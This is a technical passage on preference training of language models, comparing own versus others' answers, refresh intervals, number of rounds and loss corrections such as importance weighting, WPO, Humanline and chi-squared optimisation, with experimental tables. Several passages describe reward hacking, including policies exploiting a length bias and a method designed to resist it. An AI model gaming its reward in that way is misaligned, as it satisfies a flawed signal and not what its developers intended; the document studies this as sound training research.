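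Without a judge, drawing answers from nine models instead of two improved the average result for three of the four models trained. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, gained 2.00 points with answers from nine models and 0.82 with answers from two, compared with 3.83 with the judged data. The variety of models therefore explains only part of the judged data's advantage over the two-model data, and the judge's labels probably explain much of the rest.

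This is a warning, but it doesn't refute the original result. In the experiments on the 1B model, every chosen answer came from a model at least four times its size. Geng and colleagues succeeded with chosen answers about as good as the policy's own, and they too saw damage when both answers were far stronger, as when the chosen answer came from Gemma 2 27B and the rejected one from Gemma 2 9B. Nobody has yet tried a properly weak pair on a 1B policy. Until someone does, pairs ordered by model size are best treated as an easy-to-produce candidate to try alongside judged data, as Olmo 3's developers came to use them.

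### A pilot on the model at hand

Since results change with the model, labeller and task, a small trial of each source is worth more than a general rule. The following procedure combines the checks above:

1. Take about 10,000 prompts that resemble the intended use, and set aside several hundred more for evaluation.
2. Sample at least five answers per prompt from the policy, and collect other models' answers to the same prompts.
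3. Have one labeller judge everything, then compute the share of comparisons that own answers win against the others.
4. For each source, count how often the chosen answer is the longer one, and see whether formatting alone predicts the label.
5. Train the same starting model separately on own answers, others' answers and an equal mixture, with the same number of pairs. If a suitable pair of small models is available, add their answers as a fourth source.
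6. Try at least two learning rates per source, for instance $5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-7}$.
7. Compare the resulting models with a judge other than the labeller, separately for each kind of task, and run a few benchmarks with known answers.

With 10,000 pairs and minibatches of 128, each run takes 78 updates. The mixture reuses answers from the other runs, so it requires no extra generation.

Small differences in win rate between pilot models should not decide whose answers to train on. When win rates are around 25 per cent on 805 prompts, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their results are independent, so a gap below 4 points may be chance. Comparing the two models directly is more sensitive, and a win rate of 54 per cent is enough to be meaningful.

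| Result of the pilot | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers clearly best | The policy already samples good answers | Train on own answers and generate new ones each round |
| Others' answers clearly best | The policy rarely writes what the judge prefers | Run one round on others' answers, then repeat the pilot |
| Sources differ by task | Each source covers something the other lacks | Use the mixture, weighted towards the tasks that matter |
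| No clear difference | The sources are about equally useful, or the pilot is too small | Start with the mixture, or the cheapest source |
| All sources do harm | Unreliable labels, or too high a learning rate | Check both before generating more answers |
| The policy ranks its training pairs well but writes no better | It has learned a shortcut such as length | Add more generating models or a judge |

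Repeating the pilot after the first round is important because Zephyr's best source changed after a single pass. Choosing the better source at each step would have led to the best of the four final results for Llama 3, Zephyr, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5, and narrowly missed it for Pythia. But each step was a full round of about 480 updates, and no published experiment has measured how well a run of 78 updates predicts the result of a full round. If two sources finish close together, extending those two runs is a better use of compute than guessing which source to use for the full training.

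## Deciding how often to generate new answers and how many rounds to run

A developer who trains on the policy's own answers must decide how many updates to make before generating new ones. This interval does not change how many answers a run needs. At 128 pairs per update, 1,000 updates use 128,000 pairs, whether the policy generates them in one batch or in a thousand. A longer interval saves time because training stops less often to send new weights to the generating software and wait for answers and labels, but it also means the policy learns from older answers.

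### Older answers under four training methods

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much older answers harm training on the task of summarising Reddit posts. The policy generated $N$ minibatches at once and then made one update on each, so $N$, which ranged from 1 to 64, is the refresh interval. Every run made 256 updates with minibatches of 512, so there were only four rounds at $N=64$.

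The policy and the reward model that labelled its answers each had 410 million parameters. A "gold" reward model with 6.7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It provided the labels for training the smaller reward model and scored the final summaries against human-written ones.

PPO did best at $N=1$ and almost as well at $N=2$, then got worse as $N$ grew. But the PPO runs all lay on about the same curve of win rate against KL divergence. Older answers slowed PPO's progress along this curve without increasing the KL divergence at a given win rate. Longer training might therefore recover part of the lost performance, though no run went beyond 256 updates.

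The same test covered three other methods. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer's reward with that of the other answers to the same prompt, much as GRPO does. Best-of-2 samples two answers and fine-tunes the policy on the better one. Online DPO also samples two answers but trains on them as a preference pair.

PPO was the strongest method with fresh answers, but PPO and RLOO both lost much of their win rate as $N$ grew. The RLOO runs declined despite including a PPO-style correction for old answers, and the win rate of a variant without it fell to zero at $N=16$. Online DPO was the most robust to increasing $N$, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

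Best-of-2 also deteriorated with older answers, so seeing two answers per prompt is not enough to explain DPO's tolerance. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the tolerance comes from contrasting the two answers. This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that a loss that only raises the probability of the better answer worked well on shuffled data, but the difference is probably due to the data. Tang and colleagues' shuffled pool included answers from later, better policies, so imitating its better answers could improve the policy a lot. With a large $N$, best-of-2 can only imitate the better of two answers from an old policy.

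Larger policies were harmed less by training on old answers. With 410 million parameters, online DPO ended far from its best result at $N=16$ and $N=32$, whereas with 2.8 billion it came close to its best even at $N=64$. With a larger reward model, the policy reached the same win rate at a lower KL divergence, but old answers did no less harm, and at $N=64$ the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate. The policy size result is somewhat encouraging for developers who train much larger policies, but these summaries were at most 128 tokens long, and small changes per token add up in longer answers.

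### Generating the next answers during training

In ordinary online training with separate GPUs for generation and training, each set of GPUs sits idle while the other works. Noukhovitch and colleagues ran both jobs at once. While the policy trains on one batch, a copy of it generates the next, so the policy learns from answers written by a version of itself that is one update older.

Generating answers and training at the same time, rather than in turn, cut the training time for a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B by 38 per cent, from 230 minutes to 142. The chatbot was trained with online DPO on eight GPUs, one for generation and seven for training. With either schedule, the final model's answers beat human-written ones in 57.2 per cent of comparisons, up from 31.8 per cent before preference training.

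The appendix gives different times for the same runs, 213 and 154 minutes, a saving of 28 per cent. The timings of single updates support this smaller figure. Generation took 21 seconds and training 33, so 233 updates take about 210 minutes if the two jobs run one after the other. With both running at once, each update took 39 seconds, or 151 minutes in all. Each would ideally have taken 33 seconds, the time for training alone, but the two processes slowed each other down and had to exchange weights and answers. On school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, the saving was 41 per cent, and accuracy was 52.6 per cent compared with 52.2 for the ordinary schedule.

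A lag of one update was enough to keep both sets of GPUs busy most of the time, so this saving did not require a large $N$.

When generation takes much longer than training, or the reverse, some GPUs still stand idle. If generation is slower, the developer can make two or three updates on each minibatch, which gave the two smaller policies a higher win rate for the same number of samples. If training is slower, the developer can generate four answers per prompt instead of two and train on the best and worst. The summarisation policies then reached the same win rate in half as many updates. Both methods save time, but they increased the policy's drift, measured by KL divergence, at a given win rate.

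### Refresh intervals from one update to infinity

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the interval on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model closer in size to those that developers release. For mathematics, they trained on problems from a pool of about 260,000 with known answers, using minibatches of 64 and a verifier. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| Training | Refresh interval | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
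|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Infinite (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 1 (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 (online) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Training with an interval of 100 worked as well as training with fresh answers at every update. The differences among the last four rows are within the standard errors, which are about 1.2 points on Math500 and 5 on AMC23. Offline DPO achieved only about half the improvement.

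The age of the answers may explain only part of that gap. In the runs with intervals of 1, 10 and 100, the reference model was reset to the current policy at each refresh, while the offline run kept the original reference throughout. Resetting lets the policy move further at the same $\beta$, so the offline run was also more tightly constrained. An offline run with a smaller $\beta$ would help separate the two effects.

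The chat experiments do not have this problem, because all of them kept the original reference model. They used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and made 1,500 updates with minibatches of 32, so each prompt came up about 48 times. A reward model chose the best and worst answers. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with length control, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests:

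| Training | Refresh interval | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Infinite (offline) | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 (online) | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 (online) | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

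(The original table has the headings of its two middle columns the wrong way round. Another table in the paper repeats some of the scores under the correct headings, and the error margins also differ in form between the two benchmarks. The paper's average gains of online over offline DPO, 56.6 per cent on AlpacaEval and 45.6 on Arena-Hard, follow the wrong headings. The corrected figures are about 58 and 44 per cent.)

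The gap between offline DPO and the other methods is even larger here than in mathematics. An interval of 5 did about as well as online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues judge an interval of 10 to be similar too. Three of the four columns support this, but on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, an interval of 10 scored 7.4 points lower than online DPO, well outside the error margins.

The absolute scores deserve some caution. The reward model favoured long answers, and answers grew longer during the online and semi-online runs. To limit this effect, the researchers selected checkpoints by length-adjusted reward. Even so, online DPO's AlpacaEval score was 20 points lower with GPT-4o as judge than with the older GPT-4.

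The chat and mathematics runs had different settings, so the instability at an interval of 100 on chat prompts, mentioned earlier, does not prove that chat needs shorter intervals than mathematics. The chat runs used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the value for mathematics. They also had far fewer prompts, so 100 updates would have gone through all of them about three times before the generating model changed. Nobody has yet tried the long interval on chat with the mathematics settings.

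### Collapses that fresh answers did not prevent

Some failures in these experiments occurred even at an interval of 1, so generating answers more often would not have prevented them. In mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference model sometimes began to write extremely short answers, and its reward on validation problems fell. At the start of training, shorter answers were more often correct, and answer lengths formed two clusters, one very short and one very long. Lanchantin and colleagues think the policy exploited this pattern. Faster training made the collapse more likely. Resetting the reference model along with the generating model kept training stable, and answers gradually grew longer.

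This complicates the earlier case for a fixed reference. In mathematics, a verifier supplies reliable labels, so resetting the reference is less likely to compound a labeller's errors. For chat, where the labels came from a reward model with a length bias, the researchers kept the reference fixed.

Another problem was a fall in *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means that repeated samples are nearly the same. For mathematics, entropy fell sharply in every run that generated new answers, whether the run used DPO or GRPO. It fell less for chat. Entropy did not appear to fall in the offline run, but there the researchers measured it on answers that the current policy had not written, so they may have missed a fall.

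As entropy falls, fewer prompts yield a preference pair, which limits how many rounds are useful. The researchers added a reward for higher entropy to the loss, at several strengths, but could not reliably keep entropy stable.

DPO runs also diverged suddenly in many cases. The remedy was a change to Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and with learning rate $\eta$ it makes the update

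$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and is commonly set to $10^{-8}$. If the gradient for some weight is steady at $10^{-6}$, this setting gives an update of 99 per cent of $\eta$, almost as large as for a gradient a thousand times bigger. The weights therefore keep moving at nearly full speed near a flat part of the loss, where small gradients are mostly noise. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, the update for that weight is only 1 per cent of $\eta$, while a gradient of $10^{-3}$ still produces 91 per cent.

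Raising $\epsilon$ made collapses rarer but slowed learning. A higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can offset the slowdown. The mathematics runs used $10^{-4}$, while the chat runs kept $10^{-8}$ with a stricter limit on gradient size. When a run with a long interval between refreshes diverges, it makes sense to try a larger $\epsilon$ before refreshing more often.

Changes to the DPO loss made little difference to the mathematics runs. An extra term that raises the probability of the chosen answer did not help, probably because that probability was not falling much without it. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one did no better than training on a single random pair.

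The order of tasks did matter. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. When mathematics training came first and chat second, the final Math500 score was 33.3, so the chat stage erased the earlier gain. With chat first and mathematics second, the model scored 54.7 on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval. Training on both tasks together gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Developers planning several rounds should therefore include some problems with checkable answers in each round, or at least in the last one.

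### Intervals of a thousand updates in GRPO

GRPO runs typically make about four updates on each batch of answers. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, so a run of 4,096 updates needed only four rounds of generation.

Accuracy levelled off early with the usual clipping range because more and more tokens fell outside it and stopped contributing to learning. With a much wider range, the policy learned quickly at first and then collapsed. The collapse came from below-average answers containing a token that the policy had already made extremely unlikely. Training kept lowering the probability of the tokens after it, even though the policy would now hardly ever reach that point.

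Removing such answers from the update kept training stable. The long-interval method then matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and was on average 1.53 times as fast. This is good evidence that a policy can still learn from old answers, but the result does not carry over directly to DPO, which has a different loss and no clipping.

### Gains from further rounds

The evidence on the number of rounds is thinner than the evidence on the interval, and most published runs stop at three. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, divided the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for one round on each. They also trained the same starting model for a single round on all the prompts. Its length-controlled win rate before training was 33.4 per cent:

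| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | One round on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| SimPO | 38.9 | 41.2 | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| POWER-DL | 41.4 | 43.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages the log-probability over the tokens of an answer. Rashidinejad and Tian designed POWER-DL to resist *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits errors in what it has learned about the reward. Rare answers are the main danger, since a few unlucky labels can make a bad answer look good, or the reverse. POWER-DL adds a term that keeps chosen answers probable and gradually adjusts the labels so that rarely seen comparisons have less influence.

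DPO gained 6.6 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and only 0.2 in the third, while POWER-DL gained another 3.1 points in the third. DPO may therefore have plateaued partly because of its loss, and not only because there was nothing left to learn. POWER-DL finished 4.2 points ahead, which is less than two standard errors if the results are independent, but it also scored higher on Arena-Hard (42.1 compared with 38.8 for DPO).

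For all of these methods, one round on all the prompts scored 1 to 2.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than splitting the prompts into three rounds. On Arena-Hard, three rounds scored slightly higher for DPO and POWER-DL and clearly higher for SimPO. Kim and colleagues found that three rounds beat repeated training on the first batch, but their later rounds added new answers and labels, whereas here the total number of prompts stayed the same. New answers may also have come too rarely to help much, since each round had 20,000 prompts, or about 160 updates per pass with minibatches of 128.

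Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, ran six rounds on mathematics. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used 8,000 problems, pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. Performance had nearly levelled off after three rounds at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so they raised the temperature to 1.0 for the next two and 1.2 for the last to get more varied answers. They report further gains from this, though no run kept the temperature at 0.7 for all six rounds. The final model, DPO-VP, competed with several others built on the same base model:

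| Model | Training method | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 32.0 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | Reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning | 46.0 |
| DPO-R1-Zero | Iterative DPO on 200,000 problems | 47.0 |
| PURE-VR | Reinforcement learning | 47.7 |
| DPO-VP | Six rounds of DPO | 48.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 48.8 |

DPO-VP, PURE-VR and SimpleRL-Zero are best treated as tied. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by 0.67 points, which is more than the gap between DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero.

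The difference in compute is much clearer. DPO-VP took about a day on four GPUs, while PURE-VR took a day on eight and SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 faster ones. Each round of DPO-VP needed 2 to 2.5 hours to generate answers and one hour to train, so generation can take most of the time even in batch training.

In another experiment, Tu and colleagues updated the reward model as well as the policy in each round. The reward model scored every step of a solution and learned from about 7,500 new answers per round, labelled by a stronger language model, DeepSeek-V3. The average score of Qwen2.5 7B on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 62.7, then 64.0, then 65.8. The reward model also became better at finding errors. Updating the reward model is a promising way to keep later rounds useful, but there was no matching run with a fixed reward model, so it is unclear how much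 the updates contributed.

The benefit of each round also depends on the starting model. One round of DPO improved Qwen2.5 7B by up to 7.3 points, but Llama 3.1 8B by no more than 1.1. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to behaviours such as self-checking, which Qwen2.5 already showed and training could strengthen. If the first round barely improves the model, it makes more sense to look for a better starting model or better data than to run a second round.

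In the three-round results for DPO and POWER-DL, and in those from Tu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, the first round produced 58 to 74 per cent of the total gain. Two or three rounds are therefore a reasonable plan, and any further round should be kept only if it improves results on a held-out test.

### Choosing an interval for a new run

Suppose a developer plans 1,000 updates to an 8-billion-parameter model. Let generation and labelling take $g=21$ seconds per update and training $t=33$ seconds, the timings from the chatbot above. If every refresh adds a delay of $c$ seconds, then with an interval of $s$ updates

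$$\text{average time per update}=g+t+\frac{c}{s}$$

Without any delay the run takes 15 hours. The delay might be 10 seconds if the new weights go directly from one set of GPUs to another. It might be 5 minutes if the same GPUs have to unload the training software and load the generating software. If people label the answers, it might be two days. The total time is then:

| Delay per refresh | $s=1$ | $s=10$ | $s=100$ | $s=500$ |
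|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 17.8 hours | 15.3 hours | 15.0 hours | 15.0 hours |
| 5 minutes | 98 hours | 23.3 hours | 15.8 hours | 15.2 hours |
| 2 days | 5.5 years | 200 days | 21 days | 4.6 days |

With a delay of 10 seconds, an interval above 10 saves almost no time, so the developer may as well keep the answers fresh. With a delay of 5 minutes, the choice depends on the task. For mathematics with a verifier, 100 is a good starting point, since it matched online training and takes less than an hour longer than the minimum. For chat, the published evidence clearly supports an interval of 5 and supports 10 fairly well. An interval of 10 takes 7.5 hours longer than 100, which is probably worth the extra time given the instability at 100.

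Human labelling is too slow for short intervals. Two rounds of 500 updates are practical, and ten rounds of 100 are possible if three weeks is acceptable. Alternatively, people can label one batch, which is used to train a reward model that labels later batches. This brings the delay back down to minutes.

Generating the next batch of answers while training on the current one can save more time than lengthening the interval. At 39 seconds per update, as in the chatbot run, 1,000 updates take 10.8 hours even with an interval of 1. This overlap works best with short intervals, because the answers are between $s$ and $2s-1$ updates old when training uses them, instead of between 0 and $s-1$. For $s=1$, the answers are one update old. For $s=100$, their average age rises from about 50 updates to about 150.

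These starting points assume a learning rate near $10^{-6}$, which Lanchantin and colleagues used for both tasks. At half that rate, an interval about twice as long is reasonable. The interval should be shorter if answers are longer or $\beta$ is smaller.

A direct test can show whether the interval is too long for the model at hand:

1. Halfway through an interval, save the policy.
2. Have the saved policy write new answers to the prompts that remain, and label them in the usual way.
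3. Make the remaining updates twice from the saved policy, once on the old answers and once on the new ones.
4. Compare the two resulting policies directly on about 500 held-out prompts.

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the policy trained on new answers wins at least 55 per cent of comparisons, halving the interval is likely to help. If the two policies are about equal, the developer can keep the interval and perhaps try a longer one. The test requires half an interval of extra generation and training, and it measures the benefit of fresh answers while holding everything else constant.

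Between such tests, a developer can check the probabilities of the stored answers for signs of trouble, which takes less work. Tian and colleagues found that before their GRPO runs collapsed, the current policy's probabilities for tokens in below-average answers fell sharply from their values at generation. DPO is designed to lower the probability of rejected answers, so a threshold from GRPO would not apply. A developer can still record the average fall at the end of each interval. If it is much larger than in earlier intervals, that is a reason to generate new answers early.

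Shrinking answer length and falling entropy are less useful for deciding how often to generate new answers, since both occurred even when all the answers were freshly generated. In mathematics, they instead suggest a problem with the reference model, the learning rate or Adam's $\epsilon$.

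## Adjusting the loss for answers the model no longer gives

Developers cannot always generate new answers more often. People may have labelled the old answers, and repeating that labelling takes days, or the answers may come from a public dataset written by models that the developer cannot run. The developer can instead keep the old answers and change the loss.

### Importance weighting

Suppose an older policy $\mu$ gave answers A and B half of the time each, and the current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. A batch of old answers then contains too many Bs. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying what each answer contributes to the update by

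$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose answers A and B each make up half of an old batch, but a fresh batch would be 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. Giving A a weight of 1.6 and B a weight of 0.4 makes them count for 80 and 20 per cent of the old batch, so its weighted average matches that of a fresh one. For a preference pair, the weight is the product of the two answers' weights.

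The correction works only if the older policy could have written everything the current one writes. If the current policy starts giving an answer C that never occurs in the old batch, reweighting A and B will not show whether C is any good.

Reinforcement learning needs the correction because its gradient is an average over the current policy's answers. DPO depends less on the correction because a preference between two answers holds regardless of who wrote them. With unlimited pairs and a policy flexible enough to fit them all, any positive weights on the pairs lead to the same DPO solution. Real policies cannot fit every pair, so the weights affect which pairs they fit best.

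### Effective sample size

An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. If the log-ratios in a 200-token answer average 0.02, its tokens are on average about 2 per cent more likely than they were under the older policy that generated them. The log-ratios sum to 4, so the answer's weight is $e^4\approx55$. In a batch with nine other answers of weight 1, it has 86 per cent of the total weight.

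The *effective sample size* (ESS) expresses how many equally weighted answers such a batch is worth:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(9+54.6)^2}{9+54.6^2}\approx1.35$$

The ten answers give an update about as noisy as one based on one or two fresh answers. Pairs make this worse because the weights of the two answers are multiplied. If both answers have a weight of $e^4$, the pair has a weight of $e^8$, or about 3,000.

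Longer answers also reduce the effective sample size (ESS). If the tokens' log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ESS of a large batch is about 14 per cent of the batch size for 200-token answers and about 0.03 per cent for 800-token answers.

### Clipping and length normalisation

The usual remedies limit the extreme weights. Applied to the same ten answers, they give:

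| Treatment | Weight of the long answer | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| Full importance weight | 54.6 | 1.35 |
| Cap all weights at 8 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Discard answers above the cap | 0 | 9.0 |
| Length-normalised weight | 1.02 | 10.0 |

Each remedy reduces noise but adds bias, meaning that the weighted batch no longer has the same average as a fresh one. With the cap, an answer that should count 55 times counts 8 times, so the update falls somewhere between one suited to the old policy and one suited to the current policy. Discarding removes the answer whose probability has risen most.

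Length normalisation averages the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it, which turns $e^4$ into $e^{0.02}$. Nearly all weights end up close to 1, so the update is stable but almost the same as with no correction.

### Smaller steps when the sample is poor

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, keep a cap on the weights and also take smaller steps when the ESS is low. To see how runs fail, they first trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics with answers up to 10 updates old. The ESS collapsed first. The KL divergence between the generating policy and the current one then shot up, and accuracy fell sharply.

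Their method, variance controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), sets the learning rate for each update to

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{off}}$ is the ESS divided by the batch size and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the same share measured on fresh answers. If fresh answers had a share of 1, the batch above would get 37 per cent of the normal learning rate. The share for fresh answers is usually a little below 1, partly because generating and training software compute slightly different probabilities.

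VCPO also changes the *baseline*, a number that reinforcement learning subtracts from every reward to reduce noise. GRPO uses the group's average reward. VCPO uses an average in which answers with large weights and large gradients count most:

$$b=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability. In the batch of ten with a cap of 8 and equal gradients, the long answer's reward has 88 per cent of the weight in the baseline. Subtracting the baseline therefore cancels most of that answer's contribution.

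The comparison with fresh answers was direct:

| Task | Fresh answers | VCPO with old answers | Largest lag, in updates | GPU hours, fresh and VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 38.4% | 41.9% | 10 | 143 and 90 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 10 | 134 and 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 26.7% | 27.8% | 2 | 420 and 169 |

Training stayed stable even at a lag of 128 updates. These runs used rewards from a verifier rather than preference pairs, so it is unclear whether the same rule would help DPO. A developer can still log the ESS during a DPO run if the generating policy's probabilities are available.

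### WPO

Many preference datasets come without those probabilities. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, proposed weighted preference optimisation for that situation, with answers that other models wrote. They imagine drawing two answers from the current policy and keeping the pair only if it happens to be in the dataset. Repeated forever, this would produce each pair in proportion to the policy's probabilities for its two answers, so WPO uses those probabilities as weights:

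$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-\,w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_c)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

The training code treats the weights as constants, so the policy cannot lower the loss by shrinking them.

With $w=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the weights would be tiny and vary enormously. WPO therefore averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens. It also divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens, which is the probability that a sampled token has on average:

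$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

If 100 next tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.01 and the sum of the squared probabilities is also 0.01, so the ratio is 1. An answer therefore does not lose weight just because the prompt allows many continuations.

WPO's weights are not true importance weights because WPO never divides by the answer's probability under the model that wrote it. An answer that this model gives often is already common in the data, and if the policy also favours it, WPO gives it a high weight as well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this weighting would be correct only if the generating model gave every answer the same probability. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in that paper's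 experiments.

In the original tests, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was as follows, averaged over five runs:

| Training data and loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| UltraFeedback, WPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| Own answers plus GPT-4 Turbo's, DPO | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Own answers plus GPT-4 Turbo's, WPO | 42.0 | 45.8 |

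Switching the loss from DPO to WPO on UltraFeedback gained 3.8 and 5.6 points, while keeping DPO and changing the data gained 17.3 and 16.0. The new data also had fresh labels from GPT-4 Turbo, and some of its answers came from the model used as the benchmark's opponent, so the policy's own answers account for only part of the larger gain. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on the policy's own answers, Llama 3 scored higher than it had with WPO on UltraFeedback, and Mistral scored slightly lower. They state that WPO does not close the gap between off-policy and on-policy training.

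Weighting pairs only by the rejected answer's probability worked about as well as full WPO, but weighting only by the chosen answer's probability was worse than plain DPO in most settings. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a policy learns most from having its own mistakes corrected. If a developer can generate only one new answer per prompt, it should probably be the rejected one.

### Humanline

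A more ambitious claim comes from Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, who report that fixed data can match fresh answers after two changes to the loss. For DPO, the procedure is:

1. For every token, compute the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, and clip it to between $-1.5$ and $1.5$.
2. Sum the clipped values over each answer, put the sums into the DPO loss in place of $\ell_\theta$, and compute the gradient. Tokens outside the range contribute nothing to it.
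3. Every $k$ updates, copy the policy's weights into the reference model just before changing the policy.

With this clipping range, a token stops contributing to the update once it is more than about 4.5 times more or less likely under the policy than under the reference. The copy in the third step comes before the update, so the reference is always at least one update behind the policy.

With $k=1$, DPO's log-ratios compare two nearly identical models, so the margin stays near zero and every pair keeps close to its full initial weight. $\beta$ also no longer limits how far the policy can drift from where it started. Humanline is not importance weighting, because the denominator comes from a recent version of the policy rather than the model that wrote the answers.

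Liu and colleagues motivate the changes with prospect theory, a behavioural economics theory that describes how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes. They argue that fresh samples are closer than fixed data to what people think a model will say, and that clipping imitates the remaining distortion. This argument assumes that findings about bets on money also apply to text, but the experimental results do not depend on that assumption.

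In those experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback prompts, and the same reward model labelled both the fixed and the fresh answers. For DPO, GRPO and a third method, fresh answers gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as fixed ones. The Humanline versions of these methods, trained on fixed answers, matched the win rates from fresh answers. With GRPO, the Humanline run took about twice as long as ordinary offline training, but less than a sixth as long as the online run.

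Moving the reference produced most of the gain, and clipping closed the rest of the gap. The reference also moved in the online runs but not in the ordinary offline ones, so part of the apparent advantage of fresh answers in this comparison probably comes from the moving reference. The same may be true of Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics results.

Humanline also worked with answers from an older policy. Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct was trained on mathematics with GRPO, generating answers either at every update or in one large batch every 64 updates. The longer interval did significantly worse with ordinary GRPO, but both schedules reached 59.3 per cent on MATH500 with the Humanline version. Copying the reference at every update made this run collapse, while copying it every $k$ updates, with $k$ from 12 to 24, kept it stable.

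The method does not make up for poor data. Training on the quarter of UltraFeedback's answers with the lowest average token log-probability under the starting model still gave significantly worse results. Those answers had averages below $-0.36$, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.70. A developer can compute these averages for a whole dataset before training, although the threshold will differ between models. The method also requires retuning the learning rate or the limit on gradient size, to between a tenth and four times its usual value.

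### Chi-squared preference optimisation

While Humanline drops the fixed anchor, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) strengthen the anchor in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep the policy near answers the data covers.

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1 per cent under the reference model and 50 per cent under the policy. Its probability has risen 500-fold, but the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 6.2. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

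$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^{2}\right]$$

Their method penalises both divergences at once. Write $z$ for the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Maximising reward minus $\beta$ times the two penalties gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)$$

where ordinary DPO has $\beta\log z$. As in DPO, the constant cancels between the two answers of a pair. The change to the code is one line that replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$.

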